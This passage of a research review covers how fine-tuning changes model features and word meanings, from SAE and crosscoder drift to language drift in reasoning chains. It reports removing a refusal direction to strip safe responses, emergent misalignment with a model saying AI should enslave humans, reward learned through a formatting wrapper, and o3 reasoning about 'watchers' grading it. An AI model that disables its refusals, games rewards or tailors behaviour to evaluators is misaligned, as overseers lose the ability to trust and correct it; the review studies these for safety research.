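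That is good evidence of drift on the selected tokens, but it doesn't show how common drift is overall, because those were the tokens on which the models differed most. The intersection ratio also counts a feature as gone if it slips from 100th strongest to 101st. Adding random noise of the same size to the base activations would show how much of the turnover comes from such near ties.

How much fine-tuning appears to change a model depends on whether one compares its activations or its SAE features. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on separate tasks and compared its activations with the original model's, first directly and then after passing both through a frozen SAE. After 2,000 examples of a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the activations at layer 22 had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals,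 while the SAE feature strengths had a similarity of 0.557. At layer 7, the figures were 0.996 and 0.874.

Both measures can mislead. The similarity between activations can stay high even when small, meaningful components change, because large components barely do. The SAE can exaggerate a small change because it sets a feature to zero below a threshold. With a threshold of 5, a feature that weakens from 5.1 to 4.9 is recorded as dropping from 5.1 to 0. Chopra's results come from one small model, so they are better evidence that the two measures can disagree than that features drift this much in general.

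Some fine-tuning substantially changes only a few features. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports this pattern for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after supervised fine-tuning on mathematical reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern after reinforcement learning. Du and colleagues trained a single SAE on activations from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and copies of it saved later in training, so each feature had the same direction throughout. They defined a feature's drift as the change in its average strength, and found that about ten features accounted for most of the change, mainly in the last layers.

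The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps, while features for the people, objects and units in the problems tended to weaken. Training rewarded correct answers only if they appeared inside a required wrapper, and the model mostly learned to supply the wrapper. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% under this strict scoring. When correct answers counted with or without the wrapper, accuracy rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%, which is within the margin of error. Adding the strengthened features to the original model raised its strict score to 19.2%, so these features alone could produce the effect.

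Labelling features by how they change during training can be misleading. One feature's average strength tracked the reward with a correlation of 0.93. A researcher who knew only that might label it "sound reasoning", but the feature fires on paragraph breaks. Much longer training, over 2,000 further steps, did raise accuracy under the lenient scoring from 30.0% to 40.8%, so reinforcement learning can improve more than formatting.

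Du and colleagues' measure of drift would also miss some reuse of features. If a feature stops responding to one twentieth of the examples and starts responding equally strongly to a different twentieth, its average strength stays the same. They did track which features were active, and the overlap with the original set fell to 0.72 by the end.

### Refusal as a test case

Galichin and colleagues looked for a specific case of reuse in Gemma 2 2B. Its chat version refuses harmful requests, while the base version has no such training. They proceeded in four steps:

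1. They averaged the chat model's activations just before its reply, separately for harmful and harmless instructions. The difference between the two averages is the refusal direction.
2. In each model, they ranked the base SAE's features by how much more strongly they responded to harmful instructions than to harmless ones.
3. They took the top features from each ranking and combined them to approximate the refusal direction as closely as possible.
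4. They removed each approximation from the chat model's activations, or added it, and observed whether the model refused.

With 64 features, the approximation based on the chat model's ranking had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, compared with 0.34 for the one based on the base model's ranking. Only five features appeared in both sets of 64, so the features most responsive to harmful instructions were largely different after fine-tuning.

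A similarity of 0.51 is low, since the approximation accounts for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length ($0.51^2=0.26$). Yet it strongly affected behaviour. Removing it from the chat model's activations reduced the share of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the true refusal direction did. Adding it made the model refuse about half of 100 harmless requests. Removing the approximation from the base model's ranking left about 70% of the responses safe, and adding it caused refusals less than 5% of the time.

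The experiment shows that features from the old dictionary can control a behaviour that appeared only after fine-tuning, but it is weaker evidence that those features changed their meaning. The chat model received its instructions in a chat template and the base model received them as plain text, so some of the difference between the rankings could come from the format. Galichin and colleagues also don't report what the 64 features responded to before fine-tuning. Without that, nobody can tell whether a feature for, say, violent crime also began to trigger refusals, which would make its old label incomplete, or whether an unrelated feature took on completely new content, which would make its old label wrong.

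### New features, or old ones that look new?

A frozen SAE describes every activation in terms of its old dictionary, so it can't reveal a feature that fine-tuning created. Model diffing is the name for methods that look directly for differences between two versions of a model. A crosscoder is a model-diffing tool that learns one dictionary for both versions at once. For each text $x$, entry $j$ has a single strength $f_j(x)$ but two directions, one for each model. Leaving out constant terms, it reconstructs the activations as

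$$\tilde h_{\text{base}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}},\qquad \tilde h_{\text{chat}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

If an entry's base direction has a length of zero, it contributes nothing to the base model's reconstruction. Researchers initially took such "chat-only" entries for concepts that the model had acquired in fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of them were products of the crosscoder's own training objective. To keep few entries active, the original design adds a penalty:

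$$\sum_j f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

This penalty can make a shared feature look new in two ways. One is complete shrinkage, where the penalty reduces one model's direction for the feature to zero. Suppose a feature contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activation and 0.15 to the base model's, and the penalty is 0.4 per unit of length. The chat direction's length $d$ minimises $(1-d)^2+0.4d$, which gives $d=0.8$. For the base model, $(0.15-d)^2+0.4d$ is smallest at $d=0$. The feature was in both models, but the crosscoder records it as chat-only.

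The other is latent decoupling. A crosscoder could represent politeness with one shared entry whose two directions each have length 1, which gives a penalty of 2 when the strength is 1. It could also use a chat-only entry and a base-only entry with the same direction, each adding a penalty of 1. The total is the same, so the penalty doesn't push the crosscoder toward the shared entry. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind.

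To detect both errors, they used a method called latent scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only entry and finds the multiple $\beta$ of it that best fits each model's activations:

$$\beta_j=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h(x_i)\right\|^2,\qquad \nu_j=\frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio $\nu$ near 0 means the entry really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Fitting the entry first to the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model, and then to what the reconstruction left out, shows which of the errors occurred.

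Minder and colleagues applied this test to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the 3,176 chat-only entries from the original kind of crosscoder failed. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, a method that keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries across a batch of texts and drops the penalty on length. Without that penalty, training no longer pushes a small base contribution to zero. Splitting one shared concept into two entries also uses up two of the fixed number of places instead of one. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only entries passed.

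The entries also helped explain the chat model's behaviour. Minder and colleagues added the top half of the 3,176 most chat-specific BatchTopK entries to the base model's activations, then ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Over nine tokens near the start of the reply, this reduced the KL divergence from the chat model's real output by 50%, compared with only 6% for the bottom half.

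Many of the entries were easy to interpret. One had a strength of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?", so it responded mainly to questions about the model's own experiences. Others responded to false statements by the user or to different reasons for refusing. About 40% were active mostly on the tokens that mark the start and end of a user's or model's turn.

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now activates in new contexts. Their refusal entries are therefore compatible with Galichin and colleagues' account of the same pair of models. If fine-tuning made an old direction respond to harmful requests, the crosscoder could give that new response a separate entry and mark it chat-only. The direction would then exist in both models, and only its response to harmful requests would be specific to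 the chat model.

### Why an old probe can survive a rotation

A probe relies on a single distinction, so it could keep working even if much else in the model had changed. Tsatsos tested this with probes that detect harmful requests. He trained them on four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and applied them unchanged to two models derived from each: the developer's chat model and a distilled reasoning model trained on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

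The training prompts came from XSTest, a set that tests whether models refuse safe requests that only sound dangerous. It pairs safe questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with unsafe ones such as "How can I kill a person?" Because the same alarming words appear in both groups, it is harder for a probe to succeed by detecting those words alone. Tsatsos always tested a probe on types of question left out of its training data. He scored each probe by AUC, the chance that it gives a random unsafe prompt a higher score than a random safe one.

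Fine-tuning rotated the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On 2,474 prompts from other sources, the AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053. In the distilled models, rotation alone would have left the probes with 82% to 86% of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts, but they kept 88% to 98%. The angle of rotation didn't predict the change in accuracy, so rotation isn't proof that a probe has failed.

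However, AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If fine-tuning raised every score by the same amount, the AUC wouldn't change, but a monitor with a fixed cut-off would flag more prompts. Anyone reusing a probe would still need some labelled examples from the new model to check the cut-off.

These probes were also partly mislabelled from the start. They flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so "sounds harmful" describes part of what they detect. Tsatsos's results suggest that this error carries over to fine-tuned models along with the probes' accuracy. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a useful precaution for similar tests. It confirms that a probe generalises on the original model before applying it to fine-tuned ones, because a probe that never worked could otherwise look like one that had drifted.

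Some tools may not transfer between models even when they share a base model, so natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into sentences, need to be tested separately. Tsatsos also looked for models trained only with reinforcement learning, but their activations were almost identical to the base models' (cosine similarity of at least 0.9998), so a probe that worked on them would have been weak evidence of transfer.

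### Which words a classifier relies on

Researchers can also track changes from the outside by measuring how much each input word affects the model's answer. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, did this while fine-tuning two small models for five passes through the training data. The models learned to classify the sentiment of film reviews and to judge whether a sentence answers a question.

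After each epoch, Dhayalkar estimated how much each token influenced the answer, called its attribution, and scaled the attributions to add up to 1. Explanation drift is 1 minus the Spearman correlation between one epoch's attributions and the next epoch's, averaged over 500 examples. Drift fell early in training, while accuracy kept improving slightly.

The "reasoning stabilization point" is the first epoch at which drift, averaged over that epoch and the next, is no higher than the median for the whole run. It was epoch 3 in every experiment, but this definition guarantees that result for any five-epoch run in which drift falls steadily. Such a run has four drift values, $D_2$ to $D_5$, and their median is the average of $D_3$ and $D_4$, which is also the two-epoch average starting at epoch 3.

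In a second experiment, Dhayalkar added a marker that revealed the correct label to 80% of the training examples, but not to the validation examples used to measure accuracy. The share of attribution going to the marker peaked around epoch 3. Peak validation accuracy was only 1.3 to 4.4 percentage points lower than without the marker, so someone who saw only the accuracy might not have noticed the shortcut. Attributions can therefore stabilize while a model relies on the wrong evidence.

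### A narrow task with broad effects

In Dhayalkar's experiment, the shortcut affected the task the models were being trained on. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour with no obvious connection to that task. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws without telling the user. When they asked the model about unrelated matters, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans or gave dangerous advice. On a set of selected questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

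No one would have expected this broad misalignment from the accurate description of the training, "writes insecure code". The cause seems to be the kind of assistant that the examples imply, rather than the code itself. In a control experiment, the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, and training on the same kind of code didn't make the model broadly misaligned.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for that assistant inside the model. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's base model, using pre-training text, and applied it to versions that had been trained further. Several features that became stronger in misaligned models corresponded to "misaligned personas". One of these, the "toxic persona" feature, controlled the misaligned behaviour most strongly, and they could use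 its activity to predict whether a model would be misaligned.

These features existed before the harmful fine-tuning, so fine-tuning appears to have strengthened them, leaving their old labels useful. "Toxic persona" describes the fine-tuned model better than "writes insecure code" does. But an SAE trained only on the base model can find only features that model already had, so the choice of method favours the conclusion that fine-tuning strengthened existing features. A crosscoder comparison could show whether it also created new ones.

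Researchers also need to distinguish misalignment from malfunction. Wang and colleagues found that some models trained for too long on code began to answer many ordinary questions with code. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to check for warning signs during training. At each checkpoint, the researchers run 115 neutral prompts through the model, measure how far its activations have moved along directions for seven traits, and use these shifts to predict its misalignment score.

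### Does post-training make models more like people?

Post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pre-training, teaches models to answer questions the way people want. Brain recordings don't clearly show whether it also brings their concepts closer to human ones. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (Aw, Montariol and colleagues, 2023) found that instruction tuning, which trains models to follow instructions, improved their predictions of brain activity by about 6% on average. It did not similarly improve their predictions of how long people spend reading each word. Gao and colleagues later found that larger models matched brain activity during reading better, but that instruction tuning made no clear difference.

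A 6% improvement is also hard to interpret, because it could come from simple properties of the text, such as word position.

In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) studied how concepts vary between individuals. One person asked for the colour of Friday might consistently choose orange, for example, and another blue. The researchers used language models to simulate groups of individuals and gave them tasks on word-colour associations and the similarity of concepts. They then compared the variation in each simulated individual's answers with the variation across the whole group, to separate real differences between individuals from randomness in each individual's answers.

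No model's answers were as diverse as people's. Models trained on human or AI preferences generally gave less diverse answers than models that had only learned to follow instructions. Because the measure uses the models' answers, it doesn't show that their underlying features became less diverse. Preference training may instead have taught the models to give the answer that most people would accept.

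A loss of variety can make a model look more human on other tests. Suppose 60% of people consider a penguin more like a robin than like a seal, and 40% disagree. A model that picks the robin 60% of the time reproduces this split, but a model that always picks the robin would score higher on most of the comparisons with people described earlier, because they use average ratings or count matching choices.

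Xu and colleagues used only base models in their description task, which gave some of the best matches between activations and human judgments. Running the task on the chat versions of the same models would show more directly whether post-training makes their conceptual structure more or less like people's.

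## Why do words change meaning when a model is rewarded for a task?

Fine-tuning can change what a model's words refer to, as well as what its features respond to. In the customer-service example, the model came to write "polite request" on rude messages because that note earned reward. The clearest experiments on this change, from 2019 to 2021, used pairs of small neural networks, or agents, that had to exchange messages to complete a task, usually after learning some English.

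### A game with two words

Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, analysed a simple game between two agents, a speaker and a listener. The speaker sees a triangle or a square and sends either "push red" or "push blue". The listener sees only the message and pushes a red or a blue button. Both earn a point if the listener pushes red for a triangle or blue for a square.

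| Speaker's code | Listener's code | What happens for a triangle | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | "Push red", then the red button | 100% |
| Swapped | Swapped | "Push blue", then the red button | 100% |
| English | Swapped | "Push red", then the blue button | 0% |
| Swapped | English | "Push blue", then the blue button | 0% |

The reward depends on the shape and the button but not on the message, so any code that both agents use, including the swapped one, earns as much as English.

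Training can arrive at the swapped code even if the listener mostly follows English at first. Let $s$ be the probability that the speaker names the right button, and $\ell$ the probability that the listener pushes the button named. The chance of success is

$$J=s\,\ell+(1-s)(1-\ell)$$

$J$ changes with $\ell$ at the rate $2s-1$, so following English more closely raises the success rate only if the speaker is right more than half the time. Suppose $s$ starts at 0.3 and $\ell$ at 0.6, which gives a success rate of 46%. The speaker usually names the wrong button, so training pushes $\ell$ down. Once $\ell$ is below 0.5, the speaker also raises the success rate by naming the wrong button more often. Both numbers end at 0, and the agents succeed every time. Jacob and colleagues prove that this happens whenever $s+\ell$ starts below 1.

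The same result implies that agents that start at 0.9 each will settle on English, so well-trained agents won't drift just because an equally good code exists. But agents can still drift, because they usually learn rare words badly and some codes earn more reward than English. A private code can drop words like "the" that may not help with the task, and can include information that an ordinary sentence leaves out.

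### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

Lazaridou and colleagues divided language drift into three kinds. In their game, the speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and the listener has to pick the right one.

| Kind | What changes | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Grammar and fluency | "it is camping camping […] camping" | Log probability of the message under a language model that doesn't see the picture |
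| Semantic | Whether the message is literally true of the picture | "Tree" for the ground | Log probability under a captioning model that does see the picture |
| Pragmatic | What the listener takes the message to mean | "Mike has a hat" | The trained listener's success rate minus people's |

Fine-tuning a captioning model on the reward alone cut its structural score from −8.6 to −442 and its semantic score from −7.7 to −280. The two scores are related, because nonsense is an improbable caption for any picture. Lazaridou and colleagues also compared the model's messages with human captions by counting shared words.

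Pragmatic drift is the hardest kind to detect. To isolate it, Lazaridou and colleagues let the speaker choose only from captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. When training changed only how the speaker chose captions, people picked the right picture 92% of the time and the trained listener did so 88% of the time. When training also changed how both agents processed images, the listener's accuracy rose to 96% and people's accuracy fell to 88%.

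In one case the speaker sent "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both pictures. People could only guess which picture it meant, but the listener picked correctly. The agents may have been using the sentence to mean "Mike has a yellow hat", or something as remote as the brightness of the image. Checking the sentence against the picture would not reveal this, because the sentence was true.

### Rewarding fluency and matching pictures

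In an earlier experiment, *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) tried to protect grammar and reference separately. One agent translated French captions into English, and a second translated that English into German. The first agent's reward was the log probability that the second assigned to the correct German caption. Both agents had already been trained to translate using transcripts of talks, so the first agent initially produced real English.

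BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how much of its wording matches a human translation. The German score measures success at the task, and a fall in the English score measures drift. The fluency model in these results learned from Wikipedia articles:

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Second agent only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
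| Both agents, task reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Task reward and pictures | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Task reward and fluency | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Task reward, fluency and pictures | 23.7 | 27.9 |

In one pair of agents trained with the task reward alone, the first agent wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions that should have contained "child". Nothing in the training data linked the two words. The second agent still wrote *kind*, the German for "child", so the new meaning worked for both agents.

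The fluency reward adds the log probability of the English under a separate language model. It helps keep the English grammatical, but it requires human text to train that model, preferably text of the same kind (a model trained on captions did better than one trained on Wikipedia). A fluent sentence can still leave something out or be false. For a picture of an old man in a black jacket, the agent wrote "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", omitting the jacket's colour, and the German translation omitted it too. The agent also added quotation marks throughout its captions, because they are common in ordinary text.

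The picture reward uses another model to score how well the English matches the photograph. This keeps words tied to the things they refer to, and with it the model's English mentioned the black jacket again. But the method needs a picture for every sentence, and pictures do little to preserve the meaning of words like "because" or "yesterday".

The fluency reward restored 9 points of English BLEU, and the picture reward added only 2 more. BLEU may understate the benefit of pictures because it counts every matching word alike, even though getting "black" right may matter far more to a reader than including an article. Lee and colleagues found that the improvement from pictures was statistically significant, and they saw no swaps like "punk" when they used both rewards.

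### Learning from a briefly trained copy

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, looked for a method that needs no pictures or extra human text. They borrowed an idea from research on how languages pass from one generation to the next. Each round has four steps:

1. Copy the current agents, called students, to make teachers.
2. Train the teachers on the task for a while (4,000 steps in the translation game).
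3. Have the teacher speaker write messages, and train the student speaker to imitate them for only 200 steps.
4. Give the student listener 300 steps to adjust to its new partner, then start again.

Because the imitation stage is short, a student can pick up regular patterns but has little time to copy oddities. In most rounds, the student's English was more probable than its teacher's.

In a version of the same translation game, training on the task reward alone reduced English BLEU from 29.4 to 14.5. With seeded iterated learning, English BLEU stayed at 29.4, and the German score was slightly higher than with the reward alone (28.3 against 27.1). Lu and colleagues also gave the English captions to a separate model that had to find the matching picture among 20. It succeeded 21.9% of the time before the game, 9.7% after training on the reward alone, and 21.7% after seeded iterated learning.

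The method preserves regular patterns, including much of grammar, but it doesn't directly tie words to what they refer to. If a teacher called every child a punk, a student could easily learn the habit because it is perfectly regular. Rare words still came out wrong, as in "a man that the datawall of the datad" for a man climbing a rock wall. The method holds back drift but doesn't remove the incentive for it, so the repeated rounds have to continue for as long as the training does. When Lu and colleagues stopped them and went back to ordinary training, the English deteriorated at once while the task score kept rising.

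A simpler method, mixing the original human translations into training, did nearly as well. It scored 29.7 for English and 27.4 for German, and did slightly better on the picture test, at 23.7%. Giving these translations five times the weight cut the German score to 24.6. In a follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) reported that training with mixed-in examples can collapse at a late stage, while seeded iterated learning lowers the probability the model assigns to human text. They combined the two methods to reduce both problems.

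### Choosing among ready-made sentences

Lazaridou and colleagues kept their captioning model frozen and used reranking. The model proposes 20 captions, and training adjusts only a small network that chooses among them.

| Speaker | Trained listener | People |
|---|---|---|
| Code learned from scratch | 98% | 50% |
| Captioning model, no task training | 77% | 78% |
| Captioning model fine-tuned on the reward | 82% | 62% |
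| The same, with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Best reranker | 83% | 86% |

People did no better than chance with the code that worked best between agents. The captioning model also worked less well for people after fine-tuning on the reward than it did with no task training. With the best reranker, people came close to the 87% success rate they achieved with human captions chosen to suit the pair of pictures.

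Reranking keeps a speaker's sentences grammatical, but it does less to keep its words referring to the same things. The speaker that used "tree" to mean the ground was a reranker, which picked "the tent is in the tree" from captions proposed by a frozen model. A system can therefore change how it uses a word even when the model that writes its sentences stays the same. Reranking also requires the frozen model to write 20 captions for each one used, and the speaker can never send a message that the model didn't propose. Lazaridou and colleagues expect this restriction to be serious with a general language model, whose proposals may all be irrelevant to the task.

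### Using the same words for many tasks

Jacob and colleagues tried to stabilise meanings by varying what the agents use them for. In the triangle game, they add a second task with the opposite reward, so that a triangle now calls for the blue button. Each task has its own speaker, but both speakers share one listener. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the probabilities that the two speakers say "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. The combined pull on the listener is

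$$(2s_1-1)+(1-2s_2)=2(s_1-s_2)$$

If both speakers start at 0.3, the pull on the listener is zero at first, because their errors cancel out. The listener starts at 0.6, so it usually pushes the button it is told to push. The first speaker therefore learns to say "push red" for a triangle, and the second learns to say "push blue". This makes $s_1-s_2$ positive, and the listener moves towards English. With only one task, the same starting point led to the swapped code. Jacob and colleagues prove that if the speakers start at the same value, whatever it is, and the listener starts above 0.5, the players end up using English.

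The proof depends on the tasks being different, because two copies of the original task would pull the listener in the same direction as one. It covers only agents with a single adjustable number each, so Jacob and colleagues tested the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which one network gives an order, such as "attack with dragon", and another carries it out. The orders came from a fixed list of 500 that people had written, so any drift had to be in the orders' meanings.

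One pair trained only under the original rules, while a shared executor, the network that carries out orders, trained under three sets of rules that changed which units beat which. After the same total number of games, the single-task pair won 86.9% of its games under the original rules, and the shared executor won 76.5% with its own partner. Both executors then received a new partner that had learned to give orders only from human games. The single-task executor's win rate fell 27.7 points to 59.2%, while the shared executor's fell 15.8 points to 60.7%. The smaller drop suggests that the shared executor depended less on meanings that only it and its original partner shared.

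The shared executor still drifted. Jacob and colleagues summed, over all unit types, the probability that an order to build one type produced another. The total was 2.98 for the single-task executor and 1.98 for the shared one, so drift fell by about a third but didn't disappear as it does in the theorem. The word "swordman" was especially unstable. Spearmen are slightly stronger under the original rules, so an executor that built them by mistake tended to win more. Training on many tasks keeps a word's range of uses more stable, but the tasks have to be designed, and the method would probably fail if the same mistake were rewarded in all of them.

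### What a KL penalty can and can't prevent

Developers of language models usually rely on the KL penalty. According to *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024), the penalty is meant to keep the model from moving so far from its starting version that it over-optimises the reward.

The penalty limits both structural and semantic drift because the original model's probabilities depend on the input. For a picture of a cat, the original model assigns low probability to both "camping camping" and "dog". A reward for fluency would discourage only "camping camping". In the cartoon game, the penalty raised the structural score from −442 to −11.8 and the semantic score from −280 to −10.8.

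However, some improbable changes are improvements. Suppose the original speaker sees a tabby and says "cat" 90% of the time, "tabby" 5% and "dog" 5%. The other picture shows a black cat, so "tabby" would tell anyone which one to pick. "Dog" would work only with a listener that had learned a private code. If training makes the speaker always say "tabby", the divergence is ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0, and it is the same if the speaker always says "dog". The better description and the false one therefore get the same penalty, and they also get the same reward if the listener has learned the code.

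Changing the strength of the penalty doesn't solve this. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) explains that a penalty that is too strong blocks the intended change, while one that is too weak lets the model exploit the reward at the expense of coherence. It cites Ziegler and colleagues, who found in 2019 that letting a model move further from the original earned more reward but made its text less natural. The KL penalty used in training natural language autoencoders has the same limit.

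A KL penalty on the speaker also doesn't stop the listener from changing its interpretation. This may be why people did worse with the penalised speaker (69%) than with the untrained one (78%). When Lazaridou and colleagues trained the speaker with a fixed listener, people's success rose to 75%.

The choice of reference model also matters. Lu and colleagues tried a KL penalty towards a general model of English captions and got worse results than with no remedy for drift. Minimising this divergence rewards varied messages as well as probable ones, and the variety made drift worse. Their reference model was not given the French sentence, so the experiment did not test a penalty towards the original speaker.

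### From small agents to present models

These agents had tiny vocabularies or limited training, while today's language models have seen most words in a huge number of contexts. The triangle game suggests that the meanings of well-learned words should be harder to change. But reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards still leaves the chain of thought unscored, much as the game leaves the message unscored. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that such a reward sets no upper limit on language drift, whereas supervised fine-tuning on example texts does. Their proof doesn't predict how much drift training will cause.

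The difference between fixed and adapting listeners probably carries over too. People who read a model's answers don't learn its private code during training, so rewards based on their judgments favor intelligible answers. But a chain of thought is read mainly by the model that writes it, so training changes how the model writes it and how it interprets it at the same time.

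## Do reasoning models drift away from ordinary language?

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers train them largely by rewarding correct final answers. The chain of thought sometimes switches languages, drops words, or refers to "the watchers" when nobody has mentioned any. Such text can be hard to read even when every word has its usual meaning, as a doctor's notes often are. It is semantic drift only if training has changed what some of the words refer to. Readers are less likely to notice this change, because the text can be easy to read and still mislead them.

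### Mixed languages

The best-known early case of such drift is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. It became good at maths and programming, but *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that its text was hard to read and switched between languages. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek began with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, including some by R1-Zero that people had corrected. It then repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language.

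In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the language reward separately on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages during training. The model trained with it kept to one language, scored about the same on a maths benchmark, and scored slightly lower on a coding benchmark. Sullivan and Koller cite R1 as evidence that making text more readable harms performance, but a slight loss on one of two benchmarks is weak support for that claim.

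Models that mix languages can also drift toward one language in particular. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that during reinforcement learning, chains of thought reverted to the main language of the pre-training text, and that performance in languages with little training text fell sharply.

None of this shows that any word changed its meaning. Bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence, so Sullivan and Koller doubt that mixing is always real drift. In OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, 0.55% of the tokens in the chain of thought were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% in GPT-5. Apollo Research, the safety organisation that counted them, found that the foreign words often made sense in context. Someone who knew both languages could read such a passage normally.

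### Unreadable passages

Other passages make no sense in any language. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose gave reasoning models hard science questions and had GPT-4o score how illegible their chains of thought were. According to Sullivan and Koller, he found that removing the illegible parts considerably reduced accuracy, which suggests a model can use text that people can't read.

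The evidence from R1 has since become much weaker. R1's weights are public, so several companies host it, and Jose's requests had gone to one called Targon. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, ran Jose's code on the same kind of questions through another host, Novita:

| | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Chains of thought scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
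| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Novita's version was more accurate as well as more readable. On the questions where Targon's text was least legible, Targon's answers were wrong 78% of the time and Novita's 48%. The most likely explanation is a fault in how Targon ran the model. Gibberish caused by such a fault isn't drift, because it doesn't come from training. Jose accepted that the new results undermined some of his paper's claims.

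He still thinks the removal experiment is interesting. An illegible passage might help a model, even if a clear one would help more. The comparison between hosts doesn't test this, as nostalgebraist agrees. But removing a passage also removes any intermediate results in it, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show that the odd wording was useful.

The scoring is uncertain too. Jose had heard that GPT-4o gave poor scores to some passages that were legible but hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes other limits of using a model as the judge, and difficulties in getting open models to reproduce the illegible text seen in OpenAI's models.

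### Is it shorthand?

DeepSeek trained a later model, V3.2, with a penalty for long chains of thought, which might lead a model to develop a compressed language of its own. *The unintelligibility is ours* looks for signs of this in V3.2's solutions to logic puzzles about events named after animals. The text became terser as it went on, losing verbs and spaces and shortening "Dog" to "Dg".

But the shorthand didn't save tokens, since "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, compared with 89 when the words were written out. The occasional Chinese also contained typing errors. In one case the model used the wrong one of two characters pronounced *dào*, an easy mistake for someone who types Chinese by sound. A model doesn't type, so it was probably imitating people's hurried typed notes.

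This is good evidence that V3.2, at least, hasn't developed an efficient new language, but it is weaker evidence against drift, because a language can change without becoming more efficient. A commenter on the post pointed to phrases from OpenAI's o3, such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", which don't resemble notes a person would write.

### "Watchers" and "Redwood"

The best evidence that words have changed their meaning also comes from o3. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied versions of the model that OpenAI saved while training it to be more capable, before any safety training. They looked for "metagaming", reasoning about how someone outside a scenario might grade or monitor the model. After reading many transcripts by hand, they found that the model often referred to these outsiders by unexpected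 names, including "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator".

They then recorded how often each word referred to something outside the scenario. The words were rare early in training but became more common later, when more of their uses referred to something outside the scenario. For example, in a made-up scenario where the model keeps a factory's temperature log, "the watchers" might at first mean the factory's inspectors and later mean whoever is scoring the test. A fluency check would miss this change, because "The watchers will see the log" is good English with either meaning.

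Part of the shift could come from a change in topic. The model reasoned about oversight more often as training went on, so it would have used any word that can refer to an overseer in that sense more often. "Aggregator" is the more convincing example of a change in meaning, because "watchers" is close to its ordinary meaning here. Researchers could separate a change in topic from a change in meaning by looking only at passages about oversight and checking whether the model used other words for overseers earlier in training.

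The word "Redwood" shows how a changed meaning can mislead a careful reader. METR, an organisation that tests models, reported that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested but wrongly attributed the test to groups such as Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that this may not have been a mistake. The model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation, so it may have meant only "safety testers".

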